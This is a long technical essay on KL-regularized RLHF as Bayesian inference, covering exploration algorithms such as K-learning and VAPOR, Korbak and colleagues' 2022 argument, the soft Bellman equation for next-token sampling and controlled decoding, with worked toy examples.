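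Soft Q-learning, the algorithm that follows from the framework, uses only the average estimate of each reward. For the second action that is 0, while every other action is worth about 1. With 100 actions and β = 1, the algorithm tries the second action about 0.4% of the time, so it takes around 270 attempts to find out whether the action is good. A smaller β makes this worse, and at β = 0.25 the algorithm tries it 0.02% of the time.

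To fix this, the paper proposes K-learning, which O'Donoghue introduced in 2018. K-learning uses the certainty equivalent from the risk-seeking formula, but averages over what the agent does not know, not over ordinary chance. At β = 1, the second action is worth log(0.5·e² + 0.5·e⁻²) = 1.33, more than any other. With 100 actions, the algorithm tries it 1.4% of the time at β = 1 and 22% of the time at β = 0.25. This share approaches 100% as β approaches zero.

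Optimism does no lasting harm here because the agent can test it. One attempt shows whether the second action has a reward of +2 or −2, and after that the certainty equivalent equals the true reward. In the safe-and-risky example the optimism persists, because even after a thousand attempts the real chance of a payoff is 10% and the probability under exact conditioning is still 94%.

In larger problems, K-learning adds to each reward a bonus that shrinks as the agent repeats the action, and it passes values back through a plain average over next states. The bonus has the same form as the variance term above, with uncertainty about the reward in place of the variance. *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023), a later paper on the method, notes that K-learning's values become the ordinary values when no uncertainty remains and the temperature goes to zero.

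O'Donoghue and colleagues also tested the algorithms on DeepSea, a grid in which the agent drops one row per step and moves left or right. Each move right carries a small penalty, and the only positive reward is in the bottom right corner, so the agent must go right every time to reach it. Soft Q-learning's learning time became unmanageable as the grid grew. K-learning still performed well, as did Thompson sampling, which draws one possible environment from the agent's beliefs before each episode and acts as if it were the true one. The pattern was the same when neural networks estimated the values. O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that algorithms from the optimality-variable framework perform very well when exploration is not the main difficulty.

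Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023) go further in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, calling the framework's posteriors "in no way related" to the true ones. They instead infer whether the truly optimal policy would visit a given state and take a given action there. They illustrate the framework's problem with a chain of L states whose far end gives a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability. At each state the agent can step right for a tiny negative reward or leave for zero reward. The average reward at the far end is zero, so soft Q-learning steps right about half the time at every state. With 20 states, it would need hundreds of thousands of episodes to reach the end.

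Stepping right is only worthwhile if the far end pays +1, so if the first step right is worthwhile, every later one is too. An agent that keeps its beliefs consistent therefore tosses a coin only at the first state, and it reaches the end in two episodes on average. The exact calculation is infeasible for most problems, so Tarbouriech and colleagues derive an approximation called VAPOR, which combines an optimism bonus with an entropy bonus and sets a separate temperature for every state and action. K-learning is roughly the special case with a single temperature. On 57 Atari games, a simplified version of VAPOR reached the peak score of a standard agent in about half as many frames.

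These papers criticize the framework as a method for exploring an unknown environment. Their argument doesn't affect the formula for π*, which takes the reward function as given. It does weaken the claim that exponentiating a reward produces beliefs about which action is best, since in the example with N actions those beliefs leave out the one fact that matters.

### Where language models meet randomness

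Text generation from a fixed prompt has deterministic transitions. If the reward is also a fixed function of the prompt and response, exact conditioning gives the same distribution as the KL-regularized optimum, so the tilted optimum has no optimism bias. Prompts, tools, users, and the reward can reintroduce randomness.

Prompts are the mildest case. If we tilt the joint distribution of prompts and responses, p(x)·π₀(y|x), by exp(r/β) and sum over responses, the probability of each prompt becomes proportional to p(x)·Z(x). Suppose the toy prompt from the first section, with Z = 3.265, is as common as a prompt whose responses all have reward 0, with Z = 1. Tilting raises the toy prompt's share of the two from 50% to 77%. The tilted distribution gives more weight to prompts that are easy to score well on. Levine notes the same problem for starting states in general, and holds their distribution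 fixed along with the transitions.

The distribution over responses to a given prompt is still π*, so an ideal model that could learn every prompt separately would learn the same policy either way. A real network shares its parameters across prompts and would fit the overrepresented ones better. The change in prompt frequencies can also be meaningless. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to one prompt changes neither π* nor the human choices that a reward model predicts, but it multiplies that prompt's Z by about 22,000 at β = 1. The formula for π* avoids this problem by normalizing separately for each prompt.

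Randomness from tools and users is a more serious problem. *AT-AT* (2026), a method for improving the tools that language-model agents use, describes a run as a random sequence of model outputs, user messages, tool calls and tool results, with randomness from both the model and the environment. *Agentic Policy Optimization via Instruction-Policy Co-Evolution* (2025) instead treats tool results as deterministic, writing each one as a function of the call, o = T(a). That suits a calculator, but a web search can return different pages for the same query, and two users can react differently to the same message.

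The assumption matters for direct preference optimization, which recovers rewards from the ratio of model probabilities. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) extends that method to agents that solve math problems with tools over several turns. Randomness in the environment adds a bias term to the derivation, and the paper's training loss is valid only if that term is zero, meaning that the history fully determines each tool result. In the safe-and-risky example, suppose an annotator compares a lucky risky attempt with an unlucky one. Under the Bradley–Terry model with rewards of 4 and −1, the annotator prefers the lucky one 99% of the time. But the agent took the same action with the same probability both times, so the method can only predict a fifty-fifty choice.

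Reinforcement learning avoids the bias if the tools actually run during training and the objective is the expected reward minus a KL penalty, because lucky results then occur at their true rate. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) uses an objective of this kind. It also masks the text that tools return, so training adjusts only the tokens the model wrote. The paper does this to keep learning focused on the model's own behaviour, but the mask has the same effect as Levine's repair, since training does not treat the tool's responses as choices the model could change.

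Masking the tool results prevents the model from learning a false prediction, but it doesn't fix the bad policy. Suppose developers let an agent make many attempts, keep those that pass the success filter and train the model to imitate them. In the example, 68% of the surviving attempts took the risk, so the model learns to take it 68% of the time. If the developers also train on the tool results, the model learns to predict a payoff 94% of the time.

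Yan, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors*, use a language model as the action prior in text-based games, including household tasks and a cooking game. They derive a KL-regularized objective by fixing the transitions, as Levine does. Their second method, which they describe as sampling from the posterior, does not train the language model. The language model proposes several actions, and the agent picks one with probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where a small separate network estimates Q. Their formula for the posterior over trajectories uses the game's ordinary transition probabilities, which is correct only if the game is deterministic. In practice, the method should still avoid the optimism bias, because the network learns Q by fitting the next-state values that actually occur, and such a fit tends towards their average.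 They report that language-model priors cut the samples needed by over 90% when learning from recorded data.

Finally, the reward may be noisy. Human raters disagree, and an automatic test can pass on one run and fail on the next. Because the KL-regularized objective averages the reward, its optimum is π₀·exp(E[r]/β)/Z. Exact conditioning replaces E[r] with β·log E[exp(r/β)], which is larger for responses with noisier scores. Suppose a program passes an unreliable test half the time, earning 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. At β = 0.1, conditioning values this program at 0.93, ahead of a program that reliably earns 0.9.

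The same inflation occurs when someone draws responses from the base model, scores each one once and reweights them by exp(r/β). Averaging several scores for each response before taking the exponential reduces it. Reinforcement learning with a new noisy score for each sample avoids this problem because each score enters the average reward linearly.

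## The 2022 argument that RLHF is variational Bayesian inference

With one prompt, a fixed reward and no randomness except in the model's choice of words, conditioning on success and KL-regularized training lead to the same distribution. Korbak and colleagues built their 2022 argument on this case. Engineers had used the KL penalty in RLHF since 2019, but Korbak and colleagues complained that few people understood its purpose. They argued that the penalty turns reward maximization into Bayesian inference, with the base model as the prior. They also suggested that reinforcement learning may be the wrong framework for training language models, which is much easier to dispute.

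### From a reward to a target

Reward maximization alone puts all the probability on the best response, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues attribute this to treating a language model, which starts out as a generative model, as a policy. A policy should choose the best action, while a generative model should capture a diverse range of samples. More exploration would not help, because a learner that had tried every possible text would still settle on the best one.

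We can make the penalized objective look like ordinary reinforcement learning by folding the penalty into the reward, which becomes r + β·(log π₀ − log π). But this modified reward changes as the model learns. In the toy example with β = 1, it is 4 for bb under the untrained model and only 1.18 under a model that has reached π*, because that model produces bb almost seventeen times as often as the base model does. Korbak and colleagues find it more natural to say that training approximates a fixed target, π*.

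### The lower bound

The 2022 paper's appendix derives the RLHF objective from a probability model. It uses the optimality variable O from control as inference, with one variable for a whole text and no separate prompt. Rewards are zero or negative, and p(O=1|y) = exp(r(y)). In the paper's example, r(y) is the log of the probability that text y is inoffensive, so p(O=1|y) is that probability, and p(y|O=1) is the base model's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

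The chance that a text from the base model has O = 1 is a sum over all possible texts, which nobody can compute. Variational inference gets around this by introducing a second distribution π, here the model in training:

$$\begin{aligned}
\log p(O=1)&=\log\sum_y p(O=1|y)\,\pi_0(y)\\
&=\log\sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{p(O=1|y)\,\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}\\
&\ge\sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{p(O=1|y)\,\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}
\end{aligned}$$

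The second line multiplies and divides each term by π(y), which turns the sum into an average over texts sampled from π. The third line uses Jensen's inequality. Because the logarithm curves downward, the log of an average is at least the average of the logs. For the numbers 1 and 4, the log of the average is 0.92 and the average of the logs is 0.69.

The last line is the evidence lower bound, usually shortened to ELBO. Since log p(O=1|y) = r(y), we can write it in two ways:

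$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\;=\;\log Z-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The left side is the RLHF objective with β = 1. The right side comes from the variational identity derived earlier from the Gibbs principle, so maximizing the objective brings π as close as possible to the posterior. The gap in Jensen's inequality is exactly KL(π‖π*).

In the toy example, with 4 subtracted from every reward as before, a base-model response has a 6.0% chance of counting as optimal. The lower bound on the log of this probability is −3.28 for the untrained model, which corresponds to 3.8%. For a model that always answers bb, the bound corresponds to 1.0%, the chance that the base model writes bb and that response counts as optimal. The other 5.0% comes from responses that this model never gives. The bound reaches the full 6.0% only for π*.

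The derivation explains why the penalty is a KL divergence from the base model, with the average taken over the trained model's responses. Those features come from the ratio π₀/π inside the logarithm, so nobody has to add them by hand. The derivation doesn't explain why anyone should want the posterior, and most of the later disagreement is about that.

Korbak and colleagues open the published paper with a diagram that labels the original language model as the prior, the reward model as the evidence and the aligned language model as the posterior. "Evidence" in the diagram means the information that changes a belief, whereas in "evidence lower bound" it means the total probability of that information. The table uses the second sense and the toy example with β = 1 and the shifted rewards.

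| Bayesian term | Counterpart in RLHF | Toy example (aa, ab, ba, bb) |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown quantity | The response y | One of the four responses |
| Prior | Base model π₀ | 0.50, 0.30, 0.19, 0.01 |
| Observation | O = 1, "this response is optimal" | Assumed; nobody observes it |
| Likelihood | exp(r/β), with r at most 0 | 0.018, 0.050, 0.135, 1 |
| Evidence | Z, the chance of O = 1 under the base model | 0.060 |
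| Posterior | Tilted optimum π* | 0.153, 0.250, 0.430, 0.167 |
| Approximating family | Every distribution the network can represent | Any four probabilities, if the network is flexible enough |
| Evidence lower bound | The objective divided by β | −3.28 before training, −2.82 at best |

### Loose ends in the derivation

Korbak and colleagues require negative rewards "for technical reasons". This requirement is natural when r is the log of a classifier's probability, as in their example, but less natural for a reward model fitted to human comparisons, which may have no maximum to subtract. Even if it has one, it is disputed whether the result should be called a likelihood.

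The derivation also sets β = 1, since any other value can be absorbed into r. This is algebraically correct, but rescaling r changes what the model is conditioning on. Suppose the classifier gives one text a 0.9 chance of being inoffensive and another a 0.3 chance. At β = 1, the update multiplies the odds between them by 3, as conditioning on inoffensiveness should. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, as if ten independent judges had each found the text inoffensive.

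The definition of O is a more confusing problem. Korbak and colleagues define O as 1 when a certain language model is optimal, yet the probability they give it depends on a single text. If the unknown quantity were the model, Bayes' rule would give a distribution over models, not π*. Their mathematics works if O = 1 means that this particular text is good enough, which is close to how Levine uses the variable for a single action.

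Some of the wording is also wrong, though this doesn't affect the conclusion. They write that minimizing the bound brings the model closer to the posterior, but training has to maximize it. In the same sentence, they call p(O=1) both the average offensiveness score and the probability that a sample is not offensive. They also state that the objective is proportional to −KL(π‖π*), which leaves out the constant β·log Z.

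Fan's 2026 paper restates the claim more carefully. It treats in-context learning (a model's adaptation to examples in its prompt), supervised fine-tuning and KL-regularized reinforcement learning in one Bayesian framework. Fan does not require rewards to be negative, keeps β in the formula throughout and calls exp(r/β) only a pseudo-likelihood. This version preserves the sound part of the 2022 claim, that the optimum has the form of a posterior and that training searches for the closest distribution the network can represent.

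### Choosing the target and reaching it

Korbak and colleagues see the main practical benefit of the Bayesian view as separating modelling from inference. They borrow these terms from probabilistic programming, where modelling means writing down what one knows as probabilities and inference means computing answers from them. For a language model, modelling is choosing the target distribution, and inference is getting samples from it.

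Exponentiating a reward is only one way to choose a target. If a chatbot must never curse, one can multiply π₀(y) by an indicator b(y) that is 1 for texts without curse words and 0 for the rest, then renormalize. (The paper defines b as 1 for texts that contain a curse, but its next sentence makes clear that the reverse is intended.) Suppose bb is the curse in the toy example. The other three responses then have probabilities of 0.505, 0.303 and 0.192, in the same proportions as before. The divergence from the base model is only 0.01 nats, since the base model rarely cursed. β has no effect on this target, because the rewards are 0 and minus infinity, which don't change when divided by β.

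Inference can be done by training, which corresponds to variational inference because it looks for the weights whose distribution is closest to the target. It can also be done by leaving the base model unchanged and simulating the target during generation. Rejection sampling, which Korbak and colleagues also call filtering, discards an unacceptable text and draws another. This takes an average of 1.01 drafts per accepted response for the curse constraint in the toy example, and about 17 for the shifted rewards, where 6% of drafts are accepted. Guided decoding avoids discarding whole texts by changing how the model chooses tokens during generation. For example, weighted decoding adds a bonus to the score of each possible next token based on features such as how specific or repetitive the word would be.

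Training takes a lot of compute once, and generating responses afterwards takes little. These methods need no training but use more compute for each response, so they are useful for trying out a target before starting a training run.

Modelling and inference fail in different ways. The faulty judge's rating of 4 for bb, which an expert would rate 0, is a modelling error, and a training run that reached its target perfectly would still fall short of what the expert wants. The shortfall that Ziegler and colleagues measured after two million samples is an inference error, and longer training removed most of it. In *Aligning language models at Anthropic*, a page that collects his posts and comments, Korbak considers modelling the more neglected job, since people rarely write down the target distribution. He expects progress on inference in any case, because it is a generic problem that many fields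 share.

In practice, the jobs have not always been clearly separated. In the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, Lambert describes early RLHF code, released in 2019, that kept adjusting β during training to hold the KL divergence near a chosen value. Each adjustment changed π*, so the inference algorithm's target depended on its own progress. Lambert reports that the more recent practice is to use a small fixed β, which keeps the target fixed.

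### The double dissociation

Korbak and colleagues support their doubts about reinforcement learning with what they call a double dissociation, a term from neuropsychology. If one patient can speak but not understand speech, and another can understand speech but not speak, the two abilities probably depend on different parts of the brain. Similarly, they claim that reinforcement learning without KL minimization ruins a language model, while KL minimization without reinforcement learning works well. They conclude that KL minimization accounts for the success of RLHF.

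Their example of KL minimization without reinforcement learning is Generative Distributional Control (GDC), which Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman published in 2021. GDC starts from a target, such as the curse-free distribution, and trains the model to match it by minimizing KL(π*‖π). The arguments are in the opposite order from RLHF, so the average is over texts from the target. Ordinary supervised training uses the same order as GDC, with the training data in place of the target. Korbak and colleagues report that GDC's results are comparable to those of KL-regularized reinforcement learning.

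The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence determines what the algorithm needs. Pretraining has many samples of human writing but no formula for their probabilities, whereas RLHF has a formula for its target π*, up to the factor Z, but no samples from it. Minimizing KL(π*‖π) without samples from π* requires drawing texts from the model in training and weighting each by π*/π. The resulting update looks like reinforcement learning with π*/π as the reward. But Korbak and colleagues are right that this method does not maximize an expected reward, because the average of π*/π over the model's own texts is always 1.

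GDC still uses people's preferences, which enter the target as the indicator b or as a tilt. Without them, π* would equal π₀ and there would be nothing to learn. GDC therefore shows that one can do without the expected-reward formalism, but it doesn't show that the reward contributes nothing to RLHF's success.

The claim that reinforcement learning fails without KL minimization is true of the exact optimum but less clear for real training runs. Lambert notes that many recent recipes for reasoning models have no KL term, yet their developers still find the models useful. These runs stop long before the collapsed optimum and limit how far each update can move the model. Korbak counts both as implicit KL penalties, so these methods can also be seen as updating a prior. However, an implicit penalty gives no formula for the posterior, and the final model depends on the path training took.

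Whether the penalized objective counts as reinforcement learning also depends partly on how the term is used. Practitioners of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning use the term even though their objective includes an entropy bonus that depends on the policy. Moving β·log π₀ into the reward turns the RLHF objective into exactly this maximum-entropy problem.

Panchenko's 2024 blog post *RLHF without RL* gives a different reason for doubting the name. The environment in RLHF consists of the model itself, and training brings in no outside data. New information enters only when engineers fit the reward model, which is supervised learning. Direct preference optimization made the question more pressing because it aims at the same π* without reinforcement learning. This fits well with the Bayesian picture, in which reinforcement learning is one of several inference algorithms. But it gives no reason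 to think that reinforcement learning describes the problem wrongly, since both descriptions have the same optimum.

A better framework should also explain or predict something that the old one doesn't. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that theirs offers little guidance on hyperparameters such as β and does not explain why reward grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence in one set of RLHF experiments.

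### Should the best answer be random?

A version of the paper also appeared on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. One commenter there liked the separation of modelling from inference but rejected the case against collapse. The commenter argued that a model should usually converge to the single answer that looks best given the information it has, and that randomness helps only when someone draws several answers and the model has no access to its earlier ones.

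Suppose a problem has two possible solutions, one with a 60% chance of being right and the other with a 40% chance. Trying the likelier one twice succeeds 60% of the time. Two independent attempts that each pick the likelier one with probability 0.6 succeed 76% of the time. But a model that remembers its first attempt can try the other solution next, so it always succeeds without any randomness. The commenter would therefore put the value of variety into the reward, and saw closeness to web text as "more of a hack". The commenter was interested in the KL penalty because it keeps the model exploring and keeps it from changing faster than the reward model can follow.

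Korbak and colleagues anticipated part of this in a footnote. They grant that in translation or summarization one may care only about the best output, but reply that a full distribution lets people measure the model's uncertainty, which is often well calibrated in large models. They add that the single most probable output is frequently poor, and that methods using many samples, such as taking the majority answer from several attempts at a question, can improve on it. These are good reasons to keep the base model's distribution available, but they apply less easily to π*, because the tilt changes the probabilities according to the reward. For example, π* gives ba 43% of the time, but this does not mean that ba has a 43% chance of being correct.

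Korbak answered the commenter with a different defence of the prior. He argued that web text contains human knowledge, rules of reasoning and values, and may already be roughly in line with what people want. The reward model then only has to adjust that distribution slightly, and it has to be accurate only on texts that resemble web text. He also said that a good Bayesian should not trust a reward model blindly. The example of the faulty judge partly supports him. A policy that only maximized reward would always have given the overrated response, bb, but the prior held the probability of that response to 17%. By the expert's scores, the trained model earned 1.11 on average, while always answering bb would have earned 0. But the best possible policy scored about twice as high as the trained model after subtracting the KL penalty, so the prior reduced the damage from the bad reward but did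 not eliminate it.

Another participant defended the penalty on two grounds. If people can never reliably judge something as difficult as whether a statement is true, staying close to existing data prevents a model from exploiting their mistakes. And if the model's purpose is to predict the world, the KL penalty lets us interpret feedback as selecting a conditional distribution of the predictor, so the trained model would still be a predictor, but of texts that meet some condition.

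Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues develop this idea in *Interactions with other approaches*, posted in February 2023. Their "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that RLHF produces a model that implements a particular conditional of the pretrained distribution, rather than, for example, an agent with goals. They think a KL penalty would be an effective way to make the hypothesis true if the result of Korbak and colleagues holds in practice.

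Their simplest case is a model that predicts camera images and earns a reward of 1 if the image contains a cat and 0 otherwise. They treat maximizing this reward as equivalent to conditioning on a cat. The tilted optimum is close to that conditional distribution only when β is small. If 1% of the base model's images contain a cat, the share rises to 2.7% at β = 1 and to 99.6% at β = 0.1. At every β, the cat images keep their probabilities relative to one another. Without the KL penalty, a model that produced the same cat image every time would also earn the maximum reward.

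Other rewards correspond to no clear condition. Training for helpfulness could yield a prediction of what a very helpful AI would write, or of what an AI pretending to be helpful would write, and both could earn the same reward. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking people for the probability that an output has some property and using the logarithm as the reward. This satisfies the 2022 derivation's requirement that rewards be negative, and at β = 1 it gives exactly the distribution conditioned on that property, if the estimates are right.

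They also report evidence that real training departs from the theory. Models trained with reinforcement learning often settle into one way of answering and neglect others that are equally good, which the posterior would not do. This is partly because pretraining and reinforcement learning use the KL divergence in opposite directions. Pretraining penalizes a model for giving too little probability to things people write, whereas training on human approval penalizes it for writing things people would not approve of, which it can avoid with a narrow repertoire. Hubinger and colleagues don't think this is necessarily bad for safety, since a model that often writes things no human would write is a poor predictor of humans. They also cite experiments by Gao and colleagues in which an explicit KL penalty raised the reward model's score, but not the true reward, at a given divergence. They think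 this suggests that explicit and implicit penalties may differ little in practice, although they doubt that the formal result covers the implicit ones.

The commenter also objected on the forum that a model that queries a search engine or talks with a user faces situations that depend on its earlier actions, and so should have an optimal policy rather than a faithful distribution. Korbak conceded much of this. A policy is a collection of distributions, one for each situation, and reinforcement learning would collapse each of them to the best action, which is arguably what one wants from an agent. He thought the disagreement came down to whether a language model should be a decision-maker acting in the world or a model of a distribution over texts. Staying close to web text might be useful to a decision-maker only as a means to good decisions, but it might be valuable in itself for a conversational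 source of knowledge and common sense. The commenter was not persuaded, and answered that anyone who values diversity should write it into the objective.

The mathematical claim is also weaker when a model interacts with users or search tools, because their responses are partly random. Korbak himself, in a comment on another post, described the optimism bias that exact conditioning produces in random environments. In such environments, as in the example with a safe and a risky action, even perfect KL-regularized training would not reach the exact posterior.

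## From the whole response to the next token: the soft Bellman equation

To sample from π* one token at a time, a language model needs next-token probabilities that account for every way the response might continue. These probabilities depend on the soft value, which is easy to define but hard to estimate.

### Summing over completions

Call the prompt plus the first few tokens of a response a prefix, s. The probability that a response from π* begins with s is the sum of π* over all the responses that do. Each of them consists of s followed by some completion c, so

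$$\pi^*(s)=\frac{\pi_0(s)}{Z}\sum_c \pi_0(c|s)\,e^{r(s,c)/\beta}$$

The sum is the average of exp(r/β) over the completions that the base model would write after s. The soft value of the prefix is β times the log of this average:

$$V(s)=\beta\log\sum_c \pi_0(c|s)\,e^{r(s,c)/\beta}$$

For the prompt alone, V is β·log Z, and for a finished response it is the reward. Dividing the probability of s followed by a token v by the probability of s gives the next-token distribution:

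$$\pi^*(v|s)=\pi_0(v|s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{V(sv)-V(s)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Since these probabilities sum to one over all tokens v,

$$V(s)=\beta\log\sum_v \pi_0(v|s)\,e^{V(sv)/\beta}$$

This is the soft Bellman equation for text. It computes the value of each prefix from the values of the prefixes one token longer, starting from finished responses. The quantity exp(V/β) is Todorov's desirability and, when no reward is positive, the message that Levine's algorithm passes backwards.

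By the Gibbs variational principle, V(s) is also the maximum, over all ways of continuing from s, of average reward minus the KL penalty.

In the toy example with β = 1, the value after an opening *a* is log(0.625·e⁰ + 0.375·e¹) = 0.497, and after an opening *b* it is log(0.95·e² + 0.05·e⁴) = 2.277. The value of the prompt is then log(0.8·e^0.497 + 0.2·e^2.277) = 1.183, which matches the log Z computed earlier.

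| Prefix | V | Next token *a*: π₀ → π* | Next token *b*: π₀ → π* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1.183 | 0.800 → 0.403 | 0.200 → 0.597 |
| *a* | 0.497 | 0.625 → 0.380 | 0.375 → 0.620 |
| *b* | 2.277 | 0.950 → 0.720 | 0.050 → 0.280 |

Multiplying along a row of choices recovers π*. For bb, 0.597 × 0.280 = 0.167.

The formula also divides the credit for a response among its tokens. For *ba*, the log of π*/π₀ is 1.094 at the first token and −0.277 at the second. These sum to 0.817, which is the reward of 2 minus log Z. Although *ba* is more likely under π* than under the base model, its second token is less likely, because *bb* is the better way to finish a response that starts with *b*. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) states this identity in general form and adds that it is a special property of the optimum. Per-token scores from another model need not satisfy it.

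Probabilists call this construction Doob's h-transform. It takes a random process and a positive function h whose current value always equals its expected value at the next step, then multiplies each transition probability by h(next state)/h(current state). Here h is exp(V/β). In diffusion models, the corresponding h is the average of exp(r/β) over the finished images that the base model would produce from the current noisy one. The steered sampler adds a scaled gradient of log h to the base model's denoising direction. Lu covers reward tilting as one way to steer a diffusion model after training.

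### Tilting each token by a local score

A simpler approach would tilt each token by the average reward of the completions the base model would write after it. In the toy example, these averages are 0.375 after *a* and 2.1 after *b*. Using them in place of the soft values gives *b* a probability of 0.584 as the first token, instead of the correct 0.597. The error is small here, and the resulting policy scores only 0.0004 below the optimum.

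It can also be large. Suppose the base model starts with token *c* or *d* with equal probability. After *c*, every completion has a reward of 3. After *d*, 10% of completions have a reward of 10 and the rest have 0. The average reward after *d* is 1, so at β = 1 the simple rule chooses *d* 12% of the time. The soft value after *d* is 7.70, and π* chooses it 99% of the time. The simple rule's policy scores 3.23 even if it makes every later choice optimally, while π* scores 7.01.

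The simple rule assumes that the base model will finish the response, but the steered model will. After *d*, the steered model can nearly always write a completion worth 10, for a penalty of about log 10 = 2.30. This optimism is justified, unlike the optimism bias in random environments, because the model itself writes the completion.

Zhang (2026) states in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* that, in general, tilting each token by its average reward under the model that generates the data produces a whole-response tilt only if the log normalizers of the steps add up to the same total for every response. In the toy example, with rewards measured relative to their average at each prefix, these totals are 0.43 for responses that start with *a* and 0.49 for those that start with *b*. The simple rule therefore makes the odds of an opening *b* too low by a factor of exp(0.055), about 5%.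 Zhang shows that using soft values instead restores the correct distribution.

*GIFT* defines a local target for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written solutions. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the probability of each demonstrated token towards one. *GIFT* instead gives the demonstrated token a reward of 1 and every other token a reward of 0, then tilts the base model's next-token distribution by these rewards. This preserves the odds among the other tokens.

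Suppose the demonstration is ba. At β = 1, the local target gives the first token *b* a probability of 0.405 and then gives *a* a probability of 0.981, so ba has a probability of 0.397. A tilt over whole responses, with one point for each token that continues the demonstration, gives ba a probability of 0.629. It gives the first token *b* a probability of 0.641 because choosing *b* also makes the second point possible, which the local target doesn't take into account.

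The paper presents the token-level rule as a surrogate and does not claim that it equals the optimum over whole responses. It used the rule to prepare models for reinforcement learning on mathematics. After the reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 59.55% on six reasoning and coding benchmarks, against 55.06% when it started from ordinary fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 39.07%, against 34.12%. The experimenters chose the strength of the tilt after a pilot comparison of post-training accuracy on mathematical benchmarks, so part of the gain may come from that selection.

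Their setting for Qwen2.5-7B corresponds to β = 0.05, which multiplies the odds of the demonstrated token by e²⁰. This raises even a base probability of one in a million to 99.8%. The target therefore barely differs from that of ordinary fine-tuning, except where the base model assigns the demonstrated token an extremely low probability.

*Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) uses another local tilt, meant to make a model's answer depend on its written reasoning and not just on the question. The reward for a token is the log of the ratio between its probability when the model can see the reasoning and its probability when the model can't. The paper proves that its sampling rule is the KL-regularized optimum for each next token. Sampling this way generally does not give the optimum for the total reward over an answer, because each step renormalizes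 without accounting for which tokens the current choice will make available later.

### Rare completions dominate the average

The soft value depends on an average of exponentials, so a few high-reward completions can largely determine it. In the toy example with β = 0.5, bb makes up 1% of the base model's responses but contributes 69% of Z. The true value of the prompt is 1.88. A sample of 50 responses has a 60% chance of containing no bb, which gives an estimate of about 1.29. With one bb, the estimate is about 2.14, so typical samples of this size miss the true value. The average reward is much easier to estimate, since bb contributes only 0.04 of its 0.72.

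The logarithm of the estimate of Z is also too low on average, by Jensen's inequality, even when the estimate itself is right on average. Decreasing β makes both problems worse, because the soft value moves from the average reward towards the highest possible reward, as *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) shows by taking the limits.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, faced this problem with a small model that writes children's stories. Their target was the base model's distribution restricted to stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Drawing stories from the base model until one met this threshold could take hundreds of thousands of attempts.

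The recursion replaces one average over complete responses with many averages over single tokens. A computer can calculate these exactly, but each depends on the values of longer prefixes, so the problem remains. Practical methods therefore train a network to predict a prefix's value and rely on it to generalize from prefixes it has seen to similar ones.

### Controlled decoding

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, freeze the base model and train a separate network, the prefix scorer, to predict the reward that a partial response will eventually receive. During generation, they multiply each token's base probability by exp(its score/β), in this notation, and renormalize.

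They train the scorer in two ways. One version fits each prefix's score to the final reward of a response that the base model completed from that prefix. The other, CD-Q, fits each prefix's score to the average score of the prefixes that extend it by one token, which lets the scorer learn from responses that other models wrote.

Both versions predict the plain average reward. Mudgal and colleagues show that the resulting policy is the unique optimum of an objective that, at each prefix, combines the average reward under base-model completions with a KL penalty on the next token alone. This policy is the simple rule from the example with *c* and *d*, and it does not generally sample from π*. They acknowledge that their formulation is "more restrictive" than the usual one over whole responses.

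Zhao and colleagues point out that ordinary reward prediction can give the correct tilt if its target is exp(r/β). In the toy example, the average of exp(r) after *b* is 9.75, the correct factor, whereas the exponential of the average reward is 8.17. But predicting exp(r/β) brings back the difficulty with rare completions.

Mudgal and colleagues also use their scorer in a cruder way that works better in practice. They draw K continuations of several tokens each, keep the one with the highest score, and repeat until the response ends. They compare this blockwise method with best-of-K, which draws K complete responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. The blockwise method returns text sooner because it does not have to finish K responses first.

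The first test rewarded a small version of Google's PaLM 2 for longer responses. With six candidates per block, CD-Q achieved about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-K with 50 complete responses. In the second test, which rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness, steering every token improved little on the other methods. The blockwise method did substantially better but did not match best-of-K. Smaller blocks generally gave worse results.

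The quality of the scorer probably explains part of this. On test data, CD-Q was 63% accurate at predicting which of two complete responses people preferred, compared with 71% for the reward model it learned from and 50% for guessing. Noise in the scores matters less when the method compares a few blocks than when it reweights the whole vocabulary at every token. The experiment does not separate this effect from the error of using the average reward in place of the soft value.

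Keeping the base model frozen also let Mudgal and colleagues use the same scorer with larger PaLM 2 models without retraining it, and it did about as well as best-of-K there. They could combine scorers for several rewards at generation time and change the weight on each without training anything again.

Several later methods still define a token's value as the plain expected reward, including *Collab*, *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025) and *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026), which uses the value function to re-rank candidate tokens. *W2S-AlignTree* (2025), which searches a tree of partial responses, instead derives its values from the soft Bellman equation.

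Direct preference optimization recovers rewards from the ratio of a tuned model to its base, and the same ratio gives the soft value of any prefix without a separate network:

$$V(s)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(s)}{\pi_0(s)}+V(x)$$

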